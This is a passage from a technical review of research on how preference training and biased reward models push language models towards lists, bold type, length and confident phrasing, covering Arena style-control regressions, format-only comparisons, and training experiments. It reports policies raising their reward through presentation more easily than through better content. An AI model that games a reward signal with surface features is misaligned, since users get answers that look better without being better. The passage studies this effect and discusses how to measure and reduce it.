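|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only (2024) | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only (2024) | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |
| Length and formatting (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emoji and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length matters far more than anything else. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual with this kind of rescaling, an answer that leads by one unit in length wins about 56% of contests between equally strong models, compared with just under 51% for a one-unit lead in lists. Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, while adding formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. Much of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for longer answers,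 which tend to contain lists.

Using this estimate instead of the 65.5% changes the calculations in the previous section. If having a list when the rival answer has none counts as a lead of two units, the bonus for a list is about 0.06 instead of 0.64. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts with lists in 20% of its answers would then end at 32% instead of 99%. But at β = 0.01, even the smaller bonus would take it to 99%. The Arena coefficients therefore weaken the claim that people strongly prefer lists, but they don't rule out a formatting habit.

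### What the regression can miss

LMSYS warned that its analysis is observational, so it can't rule out other causes. The regression gives each model a single strength, averaged over all its answers, so it doesn't account for some of those answers being better than others. If a model uses lists mainly on questions where it has several good points to make, voters who choose those answers for the points will raise the coefficient for lists. LMSYS gave the example of length, since working through a reasoning question step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

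Other features of the method could make the effect of formatting look too small. Turning a paragraph into a list with bold labels usually adds words, and the regression counts any votes gained from the extra words as an effect of length. The regression also uses the same coefficient for every kind of question. If voters liked lists in technical instructions but disliked them in replies to personal problems, the two effects would partly cancel in the average.

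Even small coefficients can move models many places on the leaderboard because many models have almost the same score. Of the five models tied for sixth before LMSYS applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell to 11th and Grok-2-mini to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected its rank more than length did: adjusting for formatting alone moved it up to eighth, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to 14th. In 2024, a developer could have raised a model several places by changing how it presented its answers, without making it more capable.

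Style control has since become standard on such leaderboards. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes open-source ranking code that includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to a rival leaderboard. These adjustments change how the public reads the rankings but not the votes themselves, so a developer who trains on the votes without a similar adjustment still receives the original signal.

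### Llama 4 and a model tuned for voters

Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena's leaderboard, a version of its new Maverick model that differed from the one the public could download. After users raised questions, LMArena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results in April 2025 and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and that it was changing its rules. By April 2026, the site's policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed only models generally available to the public.

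The statement doesn't describe how Meta customised the model, so the episode doesn't test whether preference training produces lists. It does show that a large developer tailored a version of a model to people's votes and kept it separate from the version it released.

LMArena's analysis of tone, also from April 2025, suggests what may have attracted voters. LMArena used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort answers by tone from "very negative" to "very positive". When it adjusted the rankings for length, formatting, emoji and tone, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Its example of a very positive answer is a reply to a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. The reply praises the question as "very specific and delightful", uses six emoji and is more than 200 words long.

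Very positive answers beat neutral ones in about 64% of contests, but the regression coefficients for tone are much smaller than that win rate would imply. The gap points to the problem described above, that models that wrote cheerful answers also tended to win for other reasons. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, or practically zero, which agrees with the tiny difference in the Arena counts and suggests that emoji did little to help the models that used them.

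### Shortcut or taste

If people do slightly prefer formatted answers when length and model strength are held equal, there are two possible explanations. Voters may choose the answer whose layout makes it look more careful, because checking the content would take effort. Or they may find structured answers easier to use.

Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* provided some of the early evidence that raters take shortcuts. They generated answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. The judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. One would expect this from people who judge quickly, because readers notice bad grammar at once but have to know or look up a fact to notice that it is wrong. However, the experiment concerned length and grammar, so it doesn't show whether bullets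 mislead readers in the same way.

Arena voters don't have to give reasons for their votes, so Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to infer them for 18,319 votes. It named clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%, often giving more than one reason for a vote. Formatting was not among the seven most common categories, though some of its appeal probably falls under clarity, which includes how well an answer is organised. Accuracy and clarity mattered most for computing questions, while originality and engagement mattered more in the arts. This variation is another reason to doubt that one coefficient for lists fits every request.

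These inferred reasons support the view that people value structure because it is useful. But they are GPT-4o's guesses, and its family of models has a known bias toward formatted text. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the explanations with 50 people recruited online, who chose them over the alternatives more than 70% of the time. Those people were also guessing at strangers' motives. Their agreement shows that the explanations are plausible, but a voter misled by a neat layout would probably have cited "clarity" too.

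Voters sometimes pass over the answer with the more appealing style. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set from such cases in Arena votes. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of these pairs, partly because the pairs were chosen to be difficult. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge answers rewritten to differ mainly in structure, people generally preferred more structure, as the reward models did. That preference is hard to explain by length or by better models alone.

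Comparing two versions of an answer that differ only in layout can show that layout causes readers' choices, but not whether those choices are good. To test that, researchers would need to give readers the same information as a list and as prose, then measure whether they remember it, can act on it and notice an error planted in the text. Lists might help readers remember and act on the information but make them less likely to notice the error. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. These would give a much better estimate of how layout affects votes, but they would need to include a comprehension test to show whether voters chose the better answer.

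Preference training rewards a list equally whether people chose it in haste or because it helped them. Their reason matters more when a developer wants to change the labels. If raters use layout as a shortcut for judging quality, those with the time and knowledge to check each answer should choose lists less often. If people simply like lists, careful raters will keep choosing them, and the developer will have to collect separate judgements for requests where a list is out of place.

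Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gaps in UltraFeedback are small because GPT-4 had to rate specific qualities, such as truthfulness, before its scores decided the preference. This fits the idea of a shortcut, at least for GPT-4. The gap for bold was only half a point in UltraFeedback, compared with 26 points in AlpacaEval. But the gap for lists was still nearly 7 points, so asking GPT-4 about substance did not remove their advantage.

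## Reward models tested on answers that differ only in format

The answers used to collect votes and labels differ in many ways at once, so researchers have also tested reward models on pairs of answers that differ only in format. Most of the models tested favoured bold type and lists. People who judged similar pairs seem to have favoured structured answers about as often as the models did.

### Removing a feature from an answer

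Zhang and colleagues took prompts from Chatbot Arena and generated answers with seven open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For each feature, they selected answers that contained it and made a copy of each with the feature removed, giving 200 pairs. They counted a tie as half a win, so a judge with no preference should have a win rate near 50%.

The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives four of the seven.

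| Judge | How it judges | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat model that compares two answers | 89.5% | 75.75% (or 71%) |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities and combines them | 98% | 50.5% |
| Zephyr | Chat model trained with DPO, using its implied reward | 37.5% | 50% (or 82%) |

The figures in brackets come from the paper's detailed breakdown of wins, ties and losses, which contradicts its main table. The difference is small for GPT-4 Turbo, but Zephyr has no bias towards lists if the main table's 50% is right and has one if the breakdown's 82% is right. The 82% may be a copying error, because the breakdown gives another model the same number of wins. But Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where lists are more common in preferred answers, which fits 82% better than 50%. It therefore isn't safe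 to cite Zephyr as a model with no list bias.

Zephyr favoured plain text over bold, choosing the bold version in only 37.5% of 200 pairs. With that many pairs, chance alone rarely moves a rate of 50% by more than seven points. ArmoRM had no measurable preference about lists, but it favoured the versions without hyperlinks, exclamation marks or an affirmative opening in 65% to 73% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues credit its design, which scores qualities of the content separately, with reducing format bias. That seems right for lists, but ArmoRM still favoured bold in 98% of pairs and disfavoured several other formats.

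GPT-4 Turbo could also declare a tie, and did so in 53% of the list pairs. In the rest, it chose the list about 95% of the time. Reward models such as FsfairX give each answer a number, so they almost never produce a tie. FsfairX gave the list a lower score in almost a third of pairs, so its 68.5% and GPT-4's 71% describe quite different behaviour.

### What a high win rate means

A win rate near 100% shows how consistently a reward model prefers a format, not how strongly. If two answers are identical except for bold type, even a tiny bonus for bold makes the bolded answer score higher.

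FsfairX's training data show how this can happen. The model was trained on RLHFlow, the large mixture of open datasets described in the previous section. The next table compares how often each feature appears in RLHFlow with FsfairX's win rate for that feature.

| Feature | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | FsfairX win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
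| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15% |

FsfairX favoured all four features that are more common in preferred answers and disfavoured both that are more common in rejected ones. It also ranked the features in nearly the same order as the data, where bold and lists have the largest relative advantage and emoji the largest disadvantage. This is only one reward model, but the result is good evidence that reward models can learn format preferences from small imbalances in the labels.

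The figures don't show that FsfairX exaggerated the imbalance. When only one answer in an RLHFlow pair has bold, that answer wins at least 58% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.3 under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus and applied it to every answer with bold would score the bold version higher in all 200 pairs.

Zephyr doesn't fit the pattern, because it prefers exclamation marks even though they are slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe this preference as consistent with Zephyr's training data. A looser match isn't surprising, since Zephyr's reward is a by-product of DPO, which trained it to write answers rather than score them.

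A few examples suggest that the bonus can outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues looked for cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A but switched to A once it had extra formatting. One question asked for the length of the shadow of a 60-metre building with the sun 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave the correct 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 at first chose B, which set out the mathematics more formally. When parts of A were in bold, GPT-4 chose A and gave readability as its reason.

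The other example shows how hard it is to change only the format. The question was what the last word at the end of the world would be, and the original answer offered five scenarios. The version with bold and a numbered list won, but it also left out a sentence about a scientist who realises the mistake too late. Removing formatting can change more than the format too. Unlike removing bold, removing the numbers from a list can leave fragments that no one would have written as prose, so some of the preference for lists could come from this damage to the unformatted version.

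### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to avoid that problem with a method called RATE. GPT-4o wrote ordinary answers, rewrote each one to be more structured while changing nothing else, and then rewrote the result to undo the structure. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original.

The second rewrite matters because a language model usually changes more than it is asked to. Suppose GPT-4o corrects a clumsy sentence while adding bullets. Comparing the result with the original answer would wrongly attribute the improvement to the bullets. If the second rewrite removes the bullets but keeps the corrected sentence, the correction appears in both rewritten versions and its effect cancels out. The cancellation is imperfect because one version has been rewritten an extra time.

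In place of the instruction for undoing the structure, the appendix has an instruction for GPT-4o to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a printing error. If the researchers had used that instruction, both versions would have stayed structured and the comparison would have tested tone instead of structure.

The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: structure, length, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. The questions for the structure pairs were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena. One answer might mention heart health, stronger bones and better mood in a sentence, while the other lists them as three numbered benefits. Four reward models, all trained on the 80,000 pairs in the Skywork collection, scored the answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the answers in each pair against each other.

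Three people judged each pair. Paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. They could choose a tie and had to explain their choice. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions were technical.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority choice of the three people. A reward model that prefers structure in 90% of pairs has a strong format bias by the 50% benchmark, but it could have no miscalibration if people also prefer structure in 90% of pairs.

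The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, by far their strongest preference among the features with published figures. But structure was also the feature on which their preferences differed least from people's. The paper gives miscalibration as about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another, compared with more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. It also says the models' skew towards structure equals the human rate, so people must have preferred the structured version about 90% of the time.

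The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. A reward model that favours padding or needless technical terms has therefore learned something these readers didn't want, but one that favours lists may be copying people correctly.

A more accurate reward model would reduce list-making if current models overestimate how much people like lists. If current models reflect human taste correctly, a more accurate one would still push the policy towards lists, and a developer would have to fix something else.

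### How closely the models copied people

Low disagreement on structure is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because two judges who nearly always choose structure will nearly always agree. If people and models each preferred structure in 89.5% of pairs but chose their exceptions independently, they would disagree about 19% of the time. The actual rate was only somewhat lower, at 13% to 15%. For jargon, if they chose independently at the published rates, they would disagree about 49% of the time, and the actual rate was slightly higher.

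The questions where people didn't want the extra structure matter most for a format habit. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, 95 structure pairs remained. If people preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of those, they preferred the plainer answer in 10 pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on 13% to 15% of the pairs, or 12 to 14. If models and people chose structure at the same overall rate, half of those disagreements must be cases where people chose the plainer answer and the models didn't. On average, the models would then have chosen the structured answer in 6 or 7 of the 10 pairs where people rejected it.

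Ten questions are far too few to give a precise rate, but the calculation suggests that these reward models had learned people's general preference for structure much better than the exceptions to it.

People also disagreed more often than the majority votes show. On structure, individual votes matched the majority 80.7% of the time, so more than half of the pairs must have split two to one. If agreement was similar whichever version won, individual votes favored the structured answer about 74% of the time. This is still higher than the 65.5% in Skywork's labels, and much higher than the slight preference in the Arena regression.

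The set-up probably explains some of the gap. Arena voters compare answers that differ in content, and many may hardly notice the layout. Here the content was nearly the same, so participants had little besides layout to judge, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. The instructions also told participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which could have made formatting seem more important than it would in ordinary use. The 74% doesn't apply to lists alone, because "more structured" can also mean headings, labels and a clearer order.

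The choice of questions also limits the result. A list often suits a short factual question, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not separate questions that suited a list from those that didn't. They included no long conversations or requests in other languages. Their results can't show whether people would want bullets in an apology or a short story, or whether a reward model would reward them there.

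One example shows that people don't always prefer a structured answer when its content is weak. Two answers, meant to differ only in vagueness, described how researchers in language processing had studied clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is unclear. One answer gave technical details in prose. The other was a bulleted list with headings such as "Objective and Significance" and very little under each. The human judges preferred the prose and the reward model preferred the list. The pair also shows that a rewrite can change the format unintentionally, so the reward model may have been responding to the bullets.

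### Newer reward models and length

By 2026, developers had trained new reward models, partly to remove known biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four of these, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and, for comparison, an older model built on DeBERTa. Their main experiments tested length, which accounts for much of the apparent preference for lists in Arena votes. They didn't vary lists or bold type.

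The test used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored padding would score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

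The older model had the familiar bias towards long answers and responded to length rather than to the mathematics. It did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Several of the newer models were more likely to choose the shorter, incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and conclude that the correction can go too far.

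The newer models don't necessarily penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the scores given by Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model still rose somewhat with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Longer answers to general questions may actually be better, whereas padding a finished calculation is almost always useless.

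Reward models from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what current ones reward. The direction of a bias depends on how developers built the training data, and it can reverse within a couple of years. A length penalty might well reduce the reward for lists that add words, but it would not necessarily remove a bonus for the layout itself. Finding out would require testing current reward models on pairs of answers that differ only in lists or bold.

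Fein and colleagues also tested phrasing by putting either "The answer is" or a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the same answer. All five reward models scored the direct wording significantly higher, even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on these scores would reward sounding certain, much as it might reward bullets. A hedge could sometimes give the reader useful information, so this preference is harder to dismiss as a matter of presentation.

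### The style of particular models

Stock phrasing is harder to isolate than markup, so Fein and colleagues studied it indirectly by testing whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing.

They took 2,400 prompts based on real users' requests, each with two answers, from a collection written by 24 language models. Ten other language models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then assigned each answer a probability. For a given model m, the measure of style was

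average log-probability per byte under m − the median of the same figure under the other nine models

A high value means that the answer is more likely under m than under the rest of the panel. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that is likely under every model, such as common phrases and simple sentences. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the reward.

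The correlations were weak but statistically significant for all five reward models. Their average size was about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation, and some were negative. So a reward model may favour one language model's style and penalise another's. The newest reward models were no better in this respect than the old DeBERTa one.

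Fein and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned these preferences from training data full of answers by the same model families. This fits the earlier argument that a reward model can learn to favour lists because strong models use them. Training a policy on these reward models' scores could spread one developer's phrasing to another developer's assistant.

The evidence is only correlational, though, since no one rewrote the same answer in two models' styles. One language model might assign especially high probability to clear writing, and a reward model that scored clarity highly would then seem to favour that model's style. A language model that often writes Markdown will also tend to assign it high probability, so some of the correlation may just reflect the reward model's preference for lists and headings.

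### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model will prefer an incorrect answer because of its style, which pairs with identical content can't show. It pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and gives each in a concise version, a longer plain version and a longer version with Markdown. The Hard split contains the pairs in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model has to give more weight to content than to presentation to choose correctly.

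Liu and colleagues published scores for five reward models in September 2026. The table also breaks down the models' results on the Arena votes against style from the previous section. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena votes against style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
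| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

The average on RM-Bench Hard is 52.5%. An attractive style may have cancelled most of these models' ability to identify the correct answer, or they may have lacked that ability to begin with. A reward model that can't follow the mathematics would also score about 50%, as the DeBERTa model did on answers of ordinary length. Comparing the Hard score with the score on pairs in the same style would distinguish the two explanations.

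Four of the five models date from 2024 and the newest is small, so these figures aren't the best that reward models can achieve in 2026. The Hard split also combines differences in length and Markdown, so a low score on it doesn't show that lists or bold type caused the errors.

The Skywork model did best when the better answer was objectively correct, but its scores matched the choices of fewer than a quarter of the voters who had chosen the plainer answer. Rejecting a well-presented wrong answer seems to be a different skill from recognising when a person would prefer the plainer of two acceptable answers. Format habits mostly involve choices of the second kind, such as whether to give the same facts in a paragraph or in five bullets.

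### From scores to a policy's behaviour

None of these tests can show what a policy will write after training. The first reason is that a win rate records which answer scored higher but not by how much. Two reward models could both prefer the version with a list in every pair, one by 0.01 points and the other by 1 point, and both would have a win rate of 100%. If β = 0.1 and a policy starts with lists in 20% of its answers, optimal training would lead to lists in about 22% of its answers with the first reward model and more than 99.9% with the second. Readers could estimate the pressure on a policy if researchers reported the average gap in reward alongside the win rate, together with the β that developers use with that reward model.

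The tests also don't show whether the reward keeps growing as an answer gains more formatting, because most pairs compare an answer that has the feature with one that lacks it. A policy can keep raising its score by adding bold phrases if each one adds a little to the reward, but not if the whole bonus comes from the first.

An average over many prompts can hide opposite effects, as in the Arena regression. ArmoRM's 50.5% for lists might mean that lists had no effect on its scores, or that they raised scores for instructions and lowered them in conversation. Distinguishing these possibilities would require separate win rates for requests that suit a list and requests that don't.

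Finally, the policy may not write answers like the ones in the test. A reward model's preference for a feature in GPT-4o's rewrites has no effect if the policy never produces that feature, and it may have a large effect if the policy can add the feature more easily than it can make its answers more accurate. Fein and colleagues did not examine what models learn during RLHF, and they point out that the starting policy, the training algorithm and how answers are sampled may all matter.

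## Training experiments that create or trace format habits

Researchers have to train a policy to find out how a format bias affects it. Zhang and colleagues changed the preference labels, trained reward models on them, and then trained policies on the reward models' scores. Their results are the strongest causal evidence that preference labels can create a format bias and that the bias changes what a model writes.

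### Adding a few hundred biased labels

The researchers began with 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, labeled using GPT-4's ratings. To get a neutral starting point, they removed every pair that contained the pattern under study, either lists or bold type, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answer with the pattern was preferred, and trained the reward model again. The table shows how often each version scored the answer with the pattern higher. The first row comes from a later experiment in the same paper, which used the same set-up without the filtering.

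| Training data | Preferred bold | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 89% | 92.5% |
| Filtered | 57.5% | 51% |
| Filtered, with 0.7% biased pairs added | 88% | 77.5% |

The 0.7% is about 500 pairs if it refers to the original set. One passage in the paper gives 1.4% for the bold experiment, which may be the total for a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair.

The small percentage makes reward models look more fragile than they are. After filtering, no other pair contained the pattern, so the reward model could learn about bold only from examples in which bold won. In an ordinary dataset, bold also appears in many losing answers. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred unopposed examples are enough to create a bias, but it doesn't show that 500 bad labels would overwhelm a normal dataset.

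The unfiltered row is more relevant to real training because nobody had altered those labels, and the reward model still preferred lists more often than the deliberately biased one did. For bold, the imbalance in UltraFeedback is only about half a percentage point, yet the reward model trained on it chose bold 89% of the time. As with FsfairX, how often the model prefers a format is little indication of how strongly it prefers it.

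Filtering seems to have left a slight preference for bold, at 57.5%. If the test used 200 pairs, as the paper's other tests did, that is about two standard errors above 50%. A separate reward model, trained after the researchers deleted all pairs with bold or lists, chose bold in 49% of cases, so the leftover preference may be chance. If it is real, it could come from the underlying language model, which was trained on plenty of Markdown before any preference labels.

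### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first tested the reward models without training a policy. Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta, wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the number of answers per prompt grew, bold and lists became more common in the picked answers under all four reward models, including the filtered one. With the reward model biased towards both patterns, the share of picked answers containing bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

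These increases are modest given the reward model's strong preferences. A likely reason is that a model's answers to the same question tend to share a layout. If every candidate has a list, or none does, choosing among them can't change whether the selected answer has one. Training can produce larger increases because it changes what the policy writes.

They then trained copies of the same chat model with DPO, using a different reward model to label the answers for each copy. This is close to the ideal design for testing the second link in the claim. The copy trained with the bold-biased reward model used more bold than the copy trained with the filtered one, and the copy trained with the reward model biased towards both patterns used more of both. Everything else was the same, so the added labels must have caused these differences.

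However, even the filtered reward model made the policy format more than it had before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted pairs from the reward model's training data doesn't fully solve the problem. The reward model might still have rewarded formatting itself, or it might have rewarded thorough answers, which this chat model tends to write with bold and lists. In the second case, Shapira and colleagues' result about correlated traits would explain the increase without any format bias. Comparing answers with similar content and length would help separate the two explanations.

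### Why fresh answers amplify the habit

Llama-3-8B-it already formatted about half of its answers, so it was a poor model for watching a habit form. For their next experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 8B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It used bold in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. They trained it with the reward model biased towards both patterns and compared three methods:

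- In offline DPO, the starting model wrote answers to all 60,000 prompts, the reward model labelled them, and training used these labels once.
- In iterative DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three sets of 20,000. After training on one set, the updated policy wrote the answers for the next.
- In PPO, the policy wrote new answers throughout training.

The experiment kept the number of requests to the reward model the same for offline and iterative training, so neither had more feedback. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are adjusted for length, and MATH tests competition mathematics.

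| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 30.7% |

Bold text was rare before iterative DPO and appeared in more than a quarter of answers afterward, while the mathematics score barely changed. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a policy can change its format more easily than it can improve its content. The chat score tripled, and some of that gain is probably real. But the GPT-4 judge gives higher scores to answers with bold text, and adjusting for length doesn't correct that bias.

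Offline DPO has trouble promoting a rare feature because few of its training pairs contain it. If each pair were two random answers from the starting model, only about 440 of the 60,000 pairs would have bold in only one answer. Once the rate of bold reaches 4%, about 8% of new pairs differ in this way, so the next round of training has far more evidence that bold earns reward. Zhang and colleagues found that offline training on all 60,000 prompts produced only about as much formatting as one round on 20,000, while training on fresh answers increased formatting a lot.

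Some of iterative DPO's larger effect may come from changing the reference model rather than from the fresh answers. The researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy before each round, so by the rule for the odds, each round can multiply the odds again. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 12 and iterative DPO by about 99, so the last two rounds together multiplied them by about another 8.

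PPO normally keeps its original reference model, yet it still produced five times as much bold as offline DPO, which supports the idea that fresh answers matter for bold. For lists, PPO ended only two points above offline DPO, a difference that could easily be chance. The claim that online methods amplify formatting more is therefore well supported for bold, but the evidence for lists comes mainly from iterative DPO.

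Two models from other open projects show that a policy can acquire these habits from ordinary reward models, without anyone adding biased pairs. Their developers started from the same SFT model and used reward models trained on larger preference collections. RLHFlow's iterative DPO model used bold in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, while OpenRLHF's PPO model used bold in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. Which habit grows most seems to depend on the details of the reward and the training.

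These rates count any answer that contains the pattern, whether or not the request called for it. Part of the increase could therefore be appropriate formatting that the SFT model had failed to supply, although it is hard to explain the whole increase in bold this way.

### Formats that the labels say nothing about

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that when they applied RLHF to industrial products, models came to prefer one format whatever the prompt requested. By "format" they mean a genre, such as a technical article, an advertisement or a poem. Their explanation is also relevant to Markdown because it doesn't require any imbalance in the preference labels.

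The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Suppose every request for a technical article comes with two technical articles, one better than the other. The reward model could add five points to both without changing its training error, because the extra points cancel. If these points depended only on the prompt, they would make no difference to the policy. But a reward model scores the prompt and the answer together, so it can give the extra points to answers that look like technical articles.

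The trouble begins when the policy writes an answer of a kind that the training data never paired with that prompt. Take a request for an advertisement. The reward for an answer is its quality plus the bonus for its genre, so a technical article on the right subject wins if

quality of article + bonus for articles > quality of advertisement + bonus for advertisements

The labels included no comparisons between the two genres, so they didn't prevent the reward model from giving articles a larger bonus. In principle, lists could gain an advantage in the same way. If both answers to nearly every how-to question contain lists, the labels don't determine how much reward a list should earn in answers to other questions. Counting the lists in preferred and rejected answers would reveal no bias. But this argument can't be used to predict which format will benefit, and the arbitrary bonus could just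 as well be negative.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and answers in 20 genres and trained a reward model based on Llama-2-7B. The reward model gave technical articles unusually high average scores. For a prompt requesting an advertising phrase about healthy eating, it scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. The gap is small, but at β = 0.1 optimal training would multiply the odds of the article over the advertisement by about four.

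But in another of their examples, where the prompt requested a journal entry about the night sky, the same reward model ranked the technical article last of five genres. The bonus evidently wasn't the same for every prompt, and a few examples can't show how often the wrong genre would rank first.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and tested them on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, using GPT-4 to compare some of the answers. Those tests don't measure how often a policy writes in the wrong genre. The work therefore explains well how a reward model could favour an unrequested format and provides some evidence that one did, but its evidence about the resulting policies is much weaker.

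### How much of the reward comes from length

Earlier work on length suggests how much a policy can gain from a surface feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains long, human-labelled answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote deliberately better and worse replies. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

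To measure how much of the reward increase came from longer answers, "A Long Way to Go" grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after PPO. If PPO had improved the content, a 120-token answer should score higher after training than a 120-token answer did before. These gains at equal length accounted for only 2% of the total reward increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by making them longer.

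They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length. Policies trained on this reward did about as well as ordinary PPO in tests judged by language models instead of humans. Against the starting model, they won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%.

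The judges' preference for length can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the starting model on RLCD, the answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons. The policy trained for length won 64% with shorter answers, which averaged 98 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its answers more descriptive to lengthen them. A reward for one surface feature can therefore change others. Rewarding length may also lead to more lists, since adding items is an easy way to lengthen an answer, but the experiment didn't count lists.

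A stronger KL penalty gave mixed results. Tripling it cut the average response length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but on RLCD the average rose from 94 to 97. Balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones also worked unevenly. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model trained on balanced data can still favor longer answers.

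In response to these findings, some researchers added length to the DPO formula, as in Tülu 3, and others built reward models that score length separately. Benchmark designers also began to adjust for length. The percentages from 2023 no longer describe current reward models, some of which penalise padding.

### Tracing preference training inside a model

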